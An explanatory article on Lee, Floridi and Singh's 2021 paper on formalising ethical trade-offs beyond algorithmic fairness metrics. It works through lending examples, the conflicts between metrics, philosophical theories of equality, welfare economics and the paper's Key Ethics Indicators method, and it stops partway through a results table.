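# Lee, Floridi and Singh on formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness

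## The paper and the fairness metrics it criticises

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of computer science that studies whether automated predictions about people, such as who will repay a loan or commit another crime, put some groups at an unjust disadvantage. Much of the work consists of fairness metrics, formulas that compare a model's decisions or errors between groups or between similar individuals. In *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (2021), Michelle Seng Ah Lee, Luciano Floridi and Jatinder Singh argue that these formulas capture only one part of an algorithm's ethical effect. A lender could satisfy a metric and still give people loans they cannot afford, or demand private data from those least able to refuse. They propose that an organisation write its own measurable ethical objectives, called Key Ethics Indicators, for each use of an algorithm and compare candidate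 models on them.

Lee was then a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, where Singh and Jon Crowcroft supervised her. According to her University of Cambridge biography, she had earlier taken a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute, where she belonged to the Digital Ethics Lab and Floridi, a philosopher, supervised her. The insurer Aviva funded her doctorate, and she worked part-time at Deloitte UK on AI ethics for financial firms, which partly explains the paper's attention to the managers who must choose a model. Lee and colleagues dated their first version 31 July 2020 and posted it on SSRN, a repository for working papers, on 12 October 2020. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the final version on 12 June 2021.

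### The lending example

The paper's main example is a lender that builds a model to predict whether an applicant will default. Here "positive" means a prediction of default, and we assume the lender refuses everyone with that prediction. There are then four possible outcomes. A true positive is a refused applicant who would have defaulted. A true negative is an applicant who gets the loan and repays it. A false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, so the lender loses good business and the applicant loses a loan. A false negative is an applicant who gets the loan and defaults, which harms both the lender and the applicant.

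Counts of these outcomes give the rates that most metrics compare. The true positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of good applicants whom it flags by mistake. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged applicants who really would default. Lee and colleagues list ten criteria, most of them built from such rates and each with some ancestry in moral philosophy. Six of them come up again and again:

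- Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in each group.
- Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among creditworthy applicants in each group.
- Equal odds requires equal opportunity and also the same refusal rate, in each group, among applicants who would default.
- Positive predictive parity requires a prediction of default to be right equally often in each group.
- Individual fairness requires the same outcome for any two applicants who are alike in the respects that matter for the loan.
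- Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant's prediction would have been the same had that applicant been of another race or gender.

These metrics all suit models that sort people into classes, such as default or repayment, but not models that predict how much money a borrower will pay back.

### Why the metrics conflict

Lee described a well-known conflict between fairness metrics in a University of Cambridge profile, *Understanding 'fairness' in machine learning algorithms*. Critics of an American algorithm for forecasting crime found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as higher risk twice as often as it did white defendants. The company behind it replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. Both claims can be true of the same model, as a small numerical example shows.

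Take two groups of 1,000 loan applicants. In group A 10% would default, and in group B 30% would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 100 | 300 |
| Defaulters the model flags (true positives) | 60 | 180 |
| Defaulters the model misses (false negatives) | 40 | 120 |
| Good applicants the model flags (false positives) | 40 | 120 |
| Good applicants the model approves (true negatives) | 860 | 580 |
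| Share of defaulters flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flagged applicants who would default | 60% | 60% |
| Share of good applicants refused | 4.4% | 17.1% |

In both groups, the model catches 60% of defaulters and 60% of the people it flags would default, so positive predictive parity holds. But equal opportunity fails badly. The lender wrongly refuses 40 of 900 good applicants in group A and 120 of 700 in group B, so a creditworthy person in group B is almost four times as likely to be refused.

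No carelessness in the model is to blame. Write $p$ for a group's default rate, TPR for the true positive rate, PPV for positive predictive value and FPR for the false positive rate. Among $N$ applicants the model correctly flags $\text{TPR} \cdot p \cdot N$ defaulters. If they make up a share PPV of everyone it flags, then the number flagged by mistake is that figure times $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ good applicants gives

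$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}.$$

With TPR and PPV both at 0.6, the last two factors multiply to 0.4, so the false positive rate is 0.4 times the odds of default. Those odds are 1 to 9 in group A and 3 to 7 in group B. As long as they differ, TPR, PPV or the false positive rate has to differ too.

The lender can close the gap in wrongful refusals, but it must then either catch fewer of group B's defaulters or accept flags that are more accurate in group B than in group A. If it lowers group B's rate to 4.4% and keeps its flags 60% accurate, it will catch only about 47 of the group's 300 defaulters, against 180 before. If it still catches all 180, it can make only 31 mistaken flags, and a flag would be right 85% of the time in group B and 60% in group A. Under demographic parity, the lender would approve 90% of group B, as it does in group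 A. It could then refuse only 100 applicants, so at least 200 of the 300 defaulters would get loans.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, in a study of scores that predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem for risk scores. If a score means the same thing in every group, then the average score of defaulters, the average score of repayers, or both must differ between groups. Neither result applies when groups have identical default rates or when prediction is perfect, but lenders rarely meet either condition. The theorems show that someone must choose between fairness metrics. Lee and colleagues ask whether a 3% improvement in positive predictive parity is worth more than a 5% improvement in equal odds, which mathematics alone cannot settle.

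### What toolkits leave out

Fairness toolkits are software packages that compute these metrics for a model. Lee and colleagues name two, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and the University of Chicago's Aequitas. The survey in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) found 50 such projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, some much better maintained than others.

Lee, Floridi and Singh argue that such software hides the underlying choices by producing "pass/fail" reports on narrow definitions. As the arithmetic above implies, one model can pass on one metric and fail on another. The documentation of AI Fairness 360 describes protected attributes, such as race and gender, as dividing people into groups "whose outcomes should have parity". Lee and colleagues object that users get little guidance on when parity is the right goal, or on how much disparity is tolerable in a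 given case.

That last question matters because every pass-or-fail test needs a cut-off. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, quote a famous one from American employment guidelines of 1978. Federal agencies will generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the worked example, the lender approves 70% of group B and 90% of group A, a ratio of 78%, so it fails this test. With twenty more approvals in group B, the ratio would rise to 80% and the lender would pass. Even if all twenty went to creditworthy applicants, the lender would still refuse 100 of the 700 creditworthy applicants in that group.

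Lee and colleagues worry that fairness metrics could create false confidence. They also point to an earlier disappointment. Research on fairness in the 1960s and 1970s faded because nobody found a statistic that could settle whether a test item was fair.

For evidence about current users, Lee, Floridi and Singh rely on a study by two of them. *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee and Singh, 2021) compared six prominent toolkits with what practitioners in industry needed. According to Lee's abstract for a 2021 talk, the study used an exploratory focus group, a semi-structured interview and an anonymous survey of people who work in data science and machine learning. One practitioner said the toolkits "make everything look clear-cut, which it really isn't 'in the wild'".

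Some of the gaps concerned ease of use. In a slide summary of the study, Thirunahari lists a steep learning curve, little guidance on choosing a metric, and results that either overwhelmed users with information or simplified too much. Practitioners also wanted a "translation" for colleagues without technical training. The toolkits covered only part of the model-building process, offered little help with fixing problems once they were found, and were hard to adapt to a particular use. These findings support the paper's claim that context goes missing, though better software could resolve many of the complaints.

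The study was also limited because it relied on what people remembered and reported, without hands-on use of the tools. Lee and Singh joined a follow-up, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), in which practitioners thought aloud as they worked with toolkits.

### Six verdicts on one mortgage market

Elzayn and colleagues, at Stanford University and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, have since shown the conflict in American mortgage lending. They applied six definitions of fairness to 211.8 million mortgage applications from 2004 to 2023 and about 39.3 million loans whose repayment they could follow.

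Equal opportunity depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid, but nobody observes this directly. The researchers therefore searched for near-identical applications that seemed to come from one person trying several lenders. They estimate that over 92% of the matches are single individuals. If one lender refused such a person and another approved them, the loan's later history shows whether the refusal was a mistake. The researchers also treat these people as borrowers on the margin of approval, whose default rates should be equal across groups if lenders hold every group to the same standard.

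| Definition | What it compares | Result for Black relative to White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Refusal rates | Higher, though the gap has narrowed since about 2016 |
| Predictive parity | Default rates among approved borrowers | Higher by 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the year |
| Marginal outcome test | Default rates among borrowers with one approval and one refusal | Higher, which suggests a slightly lower bar for Black applicants |
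| Equal odds: borrowers who repaid | Share with every application approved | Lower by 6 percentage points |
| Equal odds: borrowers who defaulted | Share with every application approved | About the same, near 15% in both groups |
| Conditional statistical parity | Refusal rates among applicants with similar recorded characteristics | Higher, but estimates differ more than sixfold with the method |
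| Representativeness | Share of approved applicants against share of the lowest-risk applicants | Slightly over-represented |

Depending on the row, lenders are harsher on Black applicants, even-handed, or slightly lenient. The lenient reading is open to dispute because Elzayn and colleagues found that default models which ignore race tend to underestimate the risk of Black applicants. Lenders who rely on such models could produce the same pattern without meaning to favour anyone. Lenders also pass the four-fifths rule, since the ratio of Black to White approval rates has stayed above 80% in recent years, although the gap in refusals persists.

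A theoretical result in the same study counts more heavily against the metrics. If groups differ in default risk, a lender that approves people strictly in order of that risk and ignores race will generally violate every definition in the table except the marginal outcome test. The real data violate that test too, so the market does not behave like this hypothetical lender.

Elzayn and colleagues find strong evidence of worse outcomes for Black Americans but cannot say whether unfair decisions by lenders are the cause. They advise consulting several competing definitions of fairness together. This supports Lee, Floridi and Singh's view that any single metric can mislead, but it does not go nearly as far as their proposal to build new measures for each use.

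### Two slips in the preprint

The March 2021 preprint swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" partway through, which matters to anyone computing these metrics from it. When it introduces the lending example, a false positive is an applicant predicted to default who would have repaid. The meanings are reversed in its table of metrics, where equal opportunity, which protects creditworthy applicants from wrongful refusal, is listed as equal false negative rates. A later passage on welfare follows the table, describing false positives as approved loans that the borrower failed to repay.

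Either convention is legitimate, but mixing them causes errors. In the worked example, a developer who used the preprint's definition of a false negative and followed its table in equalising false negative rates would find that the model misses 40% of defaulters in both groups, and would report that equal opportunity holds. But the lender would be rejecting 4.4% of good applicants in group A and 17.1% in group B, which is the kind of disparity the metric is meant to detect.

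The other slip concerns positive predictive parity. The table describes it as an equal probability, among creditworthy applicants, of a prediction of repayment, which is the definition of equal opportunity. Positive predictive parity is instead an equal probability, among applicants predicted to repay, that the prediction is correct. The example model satisfies the preprint's own formula, at 60% in each group, but fails the table's verbal description, at 95.6% against 82.9%.

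Readers of the journal version should check its table against the formulas before copying a definition from it. Even when the definition is correct, the choice of label can change whether a model passes. If "positive" means a prediction of repayment, positive predictive parity compares the share of approved applicants who repay, and the same model now fails, again at 95.6% against 82.9%. Equal odds is unaffected because it compares both error rates, and swapping the labels only swaps their names.

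## What the paper takes from ethical philosophy and welfare economics

Choosing a fairness metric means deciding which differences between people may affect a decision. A lender that approves more high earners than low earners accepts income as a reason to lend. If it then requires equal approval rates for men and women, it no longer accepts income differences between men and women as a reason for different approval rates. Lee and colleagues complain that computer scientists often compare groups by race or gender without asking whether the characteristic matters to the decision. Sometimes it does, as when a doctor considers sickle cell anaemia or ovarian cancer.

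### Five layers of inequality

In *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness*, Lee, Floridi and Singh divide the differences between people into five layers of inequality. Suppose a woman applies for a loan with all five against her:

- Natural inequality: she has had a disability since birth, which limits her working hours.
- Socioeconomic inequality: her parents have no savings to help her through a bad month.
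- Talent inequality: few employers need her skills.
- Preference inequality: she puts little money aside, because she would rather spend it on her family.
- Treatment inequality: employers have discriminated against her, so her income is unstable.

Each of these raises her risk of default. A model trained on past repayments can estimate that risk well without distinguishing the causes, because the lender sees only an irregular income and an empty savings account. The layers also reinforce one another. Poor parents can afford less education for their children, which limits the children's skills, and low pay makes it harder to save.

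An accurate model therefore reproduces existing inequalities, and decisions that rely on it can make them worse. Lee and colleagues give the example of online image searches for "CEO", which return mostly white men. In 2019, 6.6% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women, so the results are roughly accurate, but they also reinforce the belief that chief executives are men.

### Which inequalities may count

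Philosophers have long disagreed about which of these differences are acceptable. The table below shows how the main positions, as Lee and colleagues summarise them, apply to the woman who wants a loan.

| Position, with the philosopher they cite | What may count against her | What may not |
|---|---|---|
| Formal equality of opportunity | Anything except discrimination | Treatment |
| Fair equality of opportunity (Rawls) | Natural, talent, preference | Socioeconomic, treatment |
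| Luck egalitarianism (Dworkin) | Her own choices, such as how much she saves | Unchosen disadvantages, such as her disability |
| Sufficiency (Walzer) | Anything, if she still has enough | Anything that leaves her without enough |
| Prioritarianism (Parfit, Scheffler) | Anything, if the worst off come first | Nothing in particular |
| Desert (Kagan) | Whatever matches what she deserves | Whatever does not |
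| Equality of outcome | Nothing | All five |

A lender satisfies formal equality of opportunity by judging everyone on the same relevant criteria, even if only people from rich families can realistically meet them. John Rawls's stricter principle of fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and ambition have the same prospects, whatever their social origin. Neither sufficiency nor prioritarianism depends on where a disadvantage came from. To apply either, the lender would need to know how badly off an applicant is and what a refusal would do to them.

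Some of the paper's attributions need care. The usual source for sufficiency is Harry Frankfurt's 1987 article *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. In *Spheres of Justice*, Michael Walzer mainly argues that different goods call for different rules of distribution and that money should not buy all of them. Lee and colleagues also call Rawls's difference principle an "exception" that permits extra inequalities if they benefit the most disadvantaged, but for Rawls it was a further restriction. Even where opportunity is fair, the talented may earn more only if the arrangement also benefits the worst off.

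### Matching metrics to philosophies

Lee and colleagues pair each fairness metric with a philosophy and find a gap in every case. They link maximum accuracy to desert, since the most accurate model supposedly gives people the loan terms they have earned. But if the data reflect past discrimination, an accurate prediction is a poor guide to what people deserve. They match demographic parity with equality of outcome, but this metric fails where groups differ for a legitimate reason.

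Individual fairness corresponds to responsibility-sensitive egalitarianism, which holds people responsible for the results of their own choices. The difficulty is deciding who counts as "similar". If discrimination has lowered women's incomes, a man and a woman with equal incomes may not be similar in the relevant way, and nobody knows how large a correction to make. Lee and colleagues trace counterfactual fairness to David Lewis's work on cause and effect, which is an odd source for a moral standard because it explains what causation is and doesn't address fairness. Counterfactual fairness is also hard to apply, since a lender rarely knows how race has affected the other facts on an application.

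Lee, Floridi and Singh assign equal opportunity, equal odds and positive predictive parity to Rawls. Despite the similar names, the equal opportunity metric is much weaker than Rawls's principle. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 applicants, 10% of group A and 30% of group B would default. Suppose that the groups have the same talent and ambition, and that the extra 200 defaulters in group B would miss payments only because their families have no money to help. A perfect model approves all 900 applicants who would repay in group A and all 700 in group B, so it satisfies the equal opportunity metric. Yet 200 people in group B have worse prospects than equally talented and ambitious people in group A purely because of their parents' wealth, which Rawls's principle forbids.

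Approving those 200 people would not solve the problem, because they could not repay the loans. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, such as schools and inheritance, and a lender cannot make up for those by moving its approval threshold. The metric also relies on recorded outcomes, so if courts convict black defendants more readily, or managers rate men as more competent, equal error rates will preserve the bias.

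Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, worked out what someone would have to believe for a metric to express Rawls's principle. They call everything for which society holds a person accountable "effort", $e$, and everything else "circumstance", $c$. Opportunity is fair if people with the same effort face the same distribution $F$ of benefits $u$ in any two circumstances $c$ and $c'$:

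$$F(u \mid c, e) = F(u \mid c', e).$$

To get equal odds from this, they treat the true outcome $Y$ (here, 1 for repayment and 0 for default) as the measure of what a person is due, and the prediction $\hat{Y}$ as what the person gets. The benefit is $u = \hat{Y} - Y$. Among people with the same $Y$, $u$ has the same distribution in both groups only if the model approves the same share of each group, which is equal odds. The proof therefore depends on the strong moral assumption that people with the same outcome are equally deserving. Under this assumption, 200 people in the example above count as less deserving because their parents are poor.

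Heidari and colleagues match predictive parity with luck egalitarianism, not with Rawls. This match assumes that people with the same predicted risk are equally accountable for it, much as the law punishes drunk drivers alike whether or not they crash. They conclude that the conflict between equal odds and predictive parity is often less troubling than it looks, since usually at most one of the two measures rests on assumptions that suit a given case.

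Other scholars pair philosophical theories with fairness metrics differently. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, derives equal opportunity from desert, on the view that people deserve reward for being well qualified. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, uses Rawls's wider theory to choose between metrics. Because scholars agree so little, these pairings are more useful for exposing hidden assumptions than for helping a developer choose a metric.

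### Effort, circumstances and the developer's role

Lee and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate borrowers' efforts from their circumstances, although many people find it natural to hold borrowers responsible for the first and ignore the second. A borrower can build up a good payment history, but this is easier with a steady job, and discrimination affects who gets one. Income and education are also partly outside a person's control, but a lender that ignored both would lose two of its best predictors of whether the borrower can repay.

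Lee, Floridi and Singh draw on the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who warned in 2008 that talk of responsibility can become a hasty excuse for blaming the "undeserving poor". In his view, it makes sense for people to bear the consequences of their choices only if they chose under equal conditions. For example, two people may both save nothing, but one of them because she has to spend everything she earns on rent.

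The economist John Roemer proposed a partial answer, which Heidari and colleagues explain with an example about jobs. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On Rawls's view, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects. Roemer would compare each person only with others in the same circumstances. Alice has the most education among the women and Ben the most among the men, so they made equal effort and should have equal prospects. Roemer's approach corrects for circumstances that hold a group back, but someone must still decide which circumstances define the groups.

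Heidari and colleagues wrote that the decision was "arguably outside the expertise of computer scientists". Lee, Floridi and Singh quote this remark and reject it, arguing that developers cannot hand the decision over to a regulator, a business leader or a risk department. But they leave out the other half of the sentence, in which Heidari and colleagues call for a proper process with "input from stakeholders and domain experts". Lee and colleagues also want subject experts involved.

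Lee and colleagues disagree with Heidari and colleagues about when the acceptable factors are sorted from the unacceptable ones. Heidari and colleagues assume that others have done this before the modelling starts, while Lee and colleagues reply that developers keep making such judgements as they work, whenever they pick input data or a measure of performance. Lee and colleagues are surely right about this, since a developer who drops postcode from a credit model has made a moral choice as well as a technical one, but that does not mean the developer should have the final say.

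### How a fairness constraint can do harm

Lee and colleagues take two main lessons from welfare economics, which studies how policies affect people's well-being. One is that a lender can improve a fairness metric and still leave people worse off, including the people it meant to help.

Their evidence is Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, who followed borrowers' credit scores through one round of lending. In their simulation a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If $\rho$ is the chance of repayment, the expected change in score is

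$$75\rho - 150(1-\rho) = 225\rho - 150.$$

A loan therefore raises a borrower's score, on average, only if their chance of repaying it is above two-thirds. Someone with an 85% chance of repaying can expect to gain about 41 points, and someone with a 60% chance can expect to lose 15.

The bank is more cautious. If a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan, it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, so without a fairness constraint it lends only to people whose scores are likely to rise. Under demographic parity, the bank generally loses less by lending to more black people than by turning away profitable white customers, because black people make up 18% of the simulated population. It therefore lends to black people with lower scores, until many of the new borrowers have less than a two-thirds chance of repaying. Using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, Liu and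 colleagues found that the average score of the black group then falls.

The result depends on the bank's costs. When a default costs ten times the profit on a good loan, the bank is so cautious that demographic parity no longer lowers the group's average. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either simulation, although Liu and colleagues prove that it can under other conditions. The harm is also less likely if the lender has been underestimating how many people in the group would repay, because the extra loans then go to people who can afford them. Elzayn and colleagues found signs that lenders instead overestimated how many Black mortgage applicants would repay.

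The model is simple. A refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged, and a loan affects only the score, so a family that gains a home and later defaults appears only as a loss. Lee and colleagues cite the study as evidence of harm "in the long-term", but it models a single round of lending, which cannot show that. It does show, however, that equal approval rates do not guarantee benefit.

Later evidence from real mortgage data is weaker than it first appears. In *AI and Housing Discrimination*, Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022) studied 2,861,627 American mortgage applications from 2019. A standard model widened the racial gap in approvals, while an algorithm designed for fairness narrowed it. They say in their abstract that the fairer algorithm left black applicants, white applicants and lenders all worse off, but in their introduction that the lender pays the cost. They also trained their models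 on lenders' past decisions, not on repayment, so the study cannot show whether the extra loans would have defaulted.

### Autonomy, fresh starts and privacy

The other lesson concerns autonomy, a person's power to make decisions about their own life. Fleurbaey objected that luck egalitarians have no principled complaint about a society where everyone starts with equal opportunities but some end up in poverty, or even as slaves. According to Lee and colleagues, he thinks real equality also requires a minimum of autonomy, decent options and competence to choose among them. If more women than men prefer badly paid jobs, he would ask why those jobs pay so badly, and would improve the "menu" of options before worrying about who picks what. Similarly, a lender could offer men and women equal access to loans that are bad for both.

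Fleurbaey also defended fresh starts. He thought that people should get new options when this leaves no one else worse off, whereas a strict believer in equal opportunity might hold them to their past choices for life. In the United States, for example, many missed payments drop off a person's credit record after seven years. The example is only partial because lenders lose useful information, and careful borrowers may resent being treated like people who once defaulted. Many countries accept these drawbacks so that one bad decision does not shut someone out of credit for good.

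Payday lenders in the United States serve people who cannot use a bank, often because of their immigration status or because they work during its opening hours. A high interest rate may accurately reflect the risk of default, and the lender may charge every group on the same basis, yet a vulnerable borrower who cannot borrow elsewhere can still end up in a cycle of debt. Lee and colleagues raise a similar concern about selling insurance to people who have just lost a relative.

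People without a credit history may have to give up some privacy to get a loan. Some lenders assess them from their web browsing, location and payment data. This can let people borrow who otherwise could not, but they have to reveal more than customers with ordinary credit records do. Location and social media data are also more likely than a credit history to reveal race or gender. In Kenya, where poor people were among the first to use digital loans, borrowers have described the combination of constant prompts to borrow, lenders' control over their data and growing interest charges as a new form of slavery.

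Fairness metrics would not show any of this, because they compare only predictions and outcomes. Two models with identical error rates would get identical results, even if one used payslips and the other browsing histories. Lee and colleagues add that people can consent properly only if they understand how a lender will use their data, which may justify choosing a simpler model over a slightly more accurate one.

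### Social welfare functions

Economists often compare gains and losses like these using a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's well-being into a single number. Lee and colleagues mention one idea of this kind, Rawls's aim of making the worst off as well off as possible, but give no formula. Their account therefore identifies what a lender should consider, but not how much approvals should weigh against defaults or privacy.

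Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, do use such a function. They multiply each person's well-being $u_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and add up the results:

$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i.$$

Equal weights give the utilitarian view associated with Jeremy Bentham, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives a version of John Rawls's view. Hu and Chen also work backwards from a model's decisions to the weights that would justify them, which shows whose interests those decisions favour most.

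Hu and Chen then examined how tightening a fairness constraint affects each group's welfare, which they measured by the share of its members who get a favourable decision. They proved that, for a common type of classifier, a stricter constraint can leave both groups worse off. For example, a lender that approves 90% of one group and 70% of another can satisfy demographic parity by approving 60% of each, but both groups then get fewer loans. Their welfare measure counts every approval as a benefit, however, so it misses the harm from bad loans that Liu and colleagues describe.

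Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, start from the "veil of ignorance", the thought experiment in which people choose the rules of society before learning who they will be. Heidari and other colleagues had already built fairness measures on this idea in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018). Liang and Lu's planner maximises

$$\sum_g p_g\,\phi(U_g),$$

where $p_g$ is the share of people in group $g$, $U_g$ is that group's average well-being and $\phi$ is a rising curve. If $\phi$ flattens as it rises, a gain to a badly off group counts for more than the same gain to a well-off one, so the planner prefers equality between groups.

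Their example is a medical treatment for two groups of equal size, where the planner knows only which group each patient is in. 80% of the first group need the treatment, as do 20% of the second. The planner treats everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, so 80% of each group get the right decision. Equal odds rules this out because it requires treating the same share of both groups. Whatever that share is, only half of all patients get the right decision. With $\phi(U) = \sqrt{U}$, welfare falls from 0.89 to 0.71 at best. The planner's choice was already equal in the sense that matters here, since both groups benefited by the same amount.

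Doctors usually know far more about their patients than this, and lenders may not legally be able to treat groups so differently. But Liang and Lu also prove a general result about demographic parity, equal odds and equality of either error rate alone. For each of these metrics, and for any planner of this kind whose patients do not all want the same decision, there is some population in which the planner and a developer bound by the metric would choose differently. They can still agree in other populations. If 80% of both groups needed the treatment, for example, treating everyone would satisfy the planner and the metric. Liang and Lu conclude that defenders of the metrics need some justification other than the veil of ignorance, not that the metrics are wrong.

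## Key Ethics Indicators: the six steps and the mortgage example

Lee, Floridi and Singh keep an organisation's objectives separate, measure each one and leave the choice to a person, whereas a social welfare function combines everything into one number. They model their Key Ethics Indicators on the key performance indicators, such as monthly sales, that companies already track. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* sets out six steps, four to take before writing any indicators and two for using them.

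### Objectives and acceptable inequalities

In step one, the organisation defines what ethical "success" would mean for the decision it wants to automate. It asks how a more accurate model would benefit customers and society, what harm each kind of error causes, and whether the decision affects any fundamental right. The answers should produce a short list of objectives. For credit, Lee and colleagues take three from the legal scholar Nikita Aggarwal: lend to people who can afford the loan, widen access for disadvantaged borrowers, and protect applicants' privacy and autonomy. An employer might instead want good performance, satisfied staff and diversity, measured respectively by annual reviews, how long people stay, and the mix of gender, age, race, region and university.

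Step two uses the five layers of inequality to decide which differences between applicants may influence the prediction. A lender might accept income and job skills, because both affect repayment, and try to exclude the effects of discrimination. Lee and colleagues expect this step to reveal at-risk groups that a standard list of protected characteristics would miss. They want the developer and the business owner to work on it together from the start, with possible input from regulators, customers and lawyers.

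### Where bias enters

Step three is to look for anything in the data or the modelling process that makes existing inequalities worse. It should produce a list of biases, each tied to the stage of development where it arose. The categories come from Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), which uses a story to show why the source of a bias matters. An engineer finds that her smile detector often misses women's smiles, so she collects more pictures of women, which reduces the problem. A colleague whose model underrates female job candidates also collects more data on women, but his model doesn't improve. His data contain human ratings of candidates rather than measures of their actual ability, so adding more ratings repeats the same prejudice.

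| Bias | What Suresh and Guttag mean by it | Lending example from Lee, Floridi and Singh |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Accurate data describe a world that conflicts with the model's intended values | Past discrimination and inequality |
| Representation | The data contain too few people of some kind | Little marketing in neighbourhoods with many minority residents |
| Measurement | The recorded features or outcomes are poor substitutes for the real ones | Unequal treatment by lenders distorts the recorded risk factors |
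| Aggregation | A single model covers groups that need different ones | Defaults follow different patterns in different racial groups |
| Evaluation | The test data or the performance measure do not suit the model's use | Predictions are less accurate for minority borrowers |
| Deployment | People use or interpret the finished system inappropriately | The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid |

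The last two lending examples fit their categories badly. Uneven accuracy, the example for evaluation bias, is a symptom that several of the other biases could cause. A better example would be a test set with so few minority borrowers that nobody notices the errors. The missing outcomes of refused applicants, the example for deployment bias, are a gap in the data, so they are closer to representation bias. Suresh and Guttag use a very similar example for representation bias, in which medical records exist only for patients whom doctors thought ill enough to screen. For deployment bias, they describe a judge who interprets a risk score in a way its designers did not expect.

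Mislabelling a bias can lead to the wrong remedy. For deployment bias, Lee and colleagues suggest continuously monitoring the line between approval and refusal, but monitoring cannot show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Lee and Floridi (2020) gave a better answer in an earlier study, *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*. If a lender believes its data exaggerate the risk of black borrowers, it should lend to more of them and learn from their repayments. Lee and Singh have since returned to the problem with other co-authors in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026), which is about lenders and others whose past decisions determine what data they get next.

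Lee and colleagues recommend a questionnaire for step three. Lee and Singh, in *Risk Identification Questionnaire for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2021), distinguish it from a checklist, which confirms that people have dealt with problems they already know about. It has a section of background questions and one section for each of the six biases. Applied to a model for detecting insurance fraud, it revealed that data on claimants with poor English were less reliable, that undetected fraud never entered the records, and that searching for fraud by area could single out racial groups. In their poster, *Risk identification questionnaire for unintended bias in machine learning development lifecycle*, Lee and Singh report that 86% of the practitioners they surveyed agreed it could "proactively diagnose unexpected issues". This is encouraging, though the figure reflects practitioners' opinions of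 the tool rather than the number of biases it found.

### Remedies outside the model

In step four, the organisation matches each inequality or bias it wants to correct with a remedy. Developers can clean the data before training, constrain the model during training or adjust its predictions afterwards. Lee and colleagues doubt that these methods are enough, because the methods assume that someone can measure the bias and remove it. Many of their own suggestions are changes to the business instead. A lender could advertise in neighbourhoods it has neglected, train its staff on unconscious bias or give them fixed criteria for recommending one type of loan over another. It could also collect new data, such as how much an applicant's income varies from month to month.

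The mortgage study shows why criteria for recommending loans might matter. The US Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures some mortgages, which are generally more expensive for the borrower. In an earlier audit, researchers found that lenders encouraged minority borrowers to consider these loans more often than white borrowers. Lee and Floridi estimated that an applicant with otherwise typical characteristics had a 36% chance of being black if the loan was FHA-insured and a 19% chance if it was not. FHA-insured applications were also less likely to succeed. Loan type is therefore related to both race and risk. Removing it from the model discards useful information, but keeping it allows the lender's steering to affect the model's predictions. The lender can address the cause by changing how staff recommend loans.

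Leaving race out of the model achieves little. Lee and Floridi excluded race, sex and the minority share of the neighbourhood from their models, then added race back. Accuracy hardly changed, because the other features already contained much of the same information. Refusals of black applicants tended to rise slightly, but they varied much more between types of model.

### Five models and two indicators

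Step five turns the objectives into indicators, builds several models and scores each one. Step six uses the scores to choose a model. Lee had sketched the idea in *Context-conscious fairness in using machine learning to make decisions* (2019), with a chart that plotted a model's overall benefit against its harm to protected groups. She expected more complex models to score higher on both, but said this needed testing.

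Lee and Floridi tried it on American mortgage applications from 2011, which lenders had reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They kept black and non-Hispanic white applicants and drew 50,000 approved and 50,000 denied applications at random. They then trained five common types of model to predict whether the lender had approved each one:

- Logistic regression adds up the applicant's features, each with its own weight.
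- K-nearest neighbours looks at the five most similar past applications.
- A classification and regression tree (CART) asks a series of yes-or-no questions.
- Naive Bayes treats every feature as a separate piece of evidence.
- A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees.

Lee, Floridi and Singh use the expected value of a lender's loans as their indicator for financial inclusion. They imagine a single lender with $1 billion, which ranks applicants by their predicted chance of repaying and lends until the money runs out. Borrowers repay everything or nothing, and all racial groups get the same terms. The expected value of a loan is its amount multiplied by the model's accuracy, so a $1 million loan under a model that is 60% accurate has an expected value of $600,000. The other indicator is the share of black applicants whom the model denies, whether or not they could have repaid.

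| Choice | Expected value of loans | Share of black applicants denied |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest instead of naive Bayes | $55.27 million higher, or about 368 median loans | 10.7 percentage points lower |
| CART instead of logistic regression | $15.6 million higher, or about 103 median loans | 3.8 percentage points higher |

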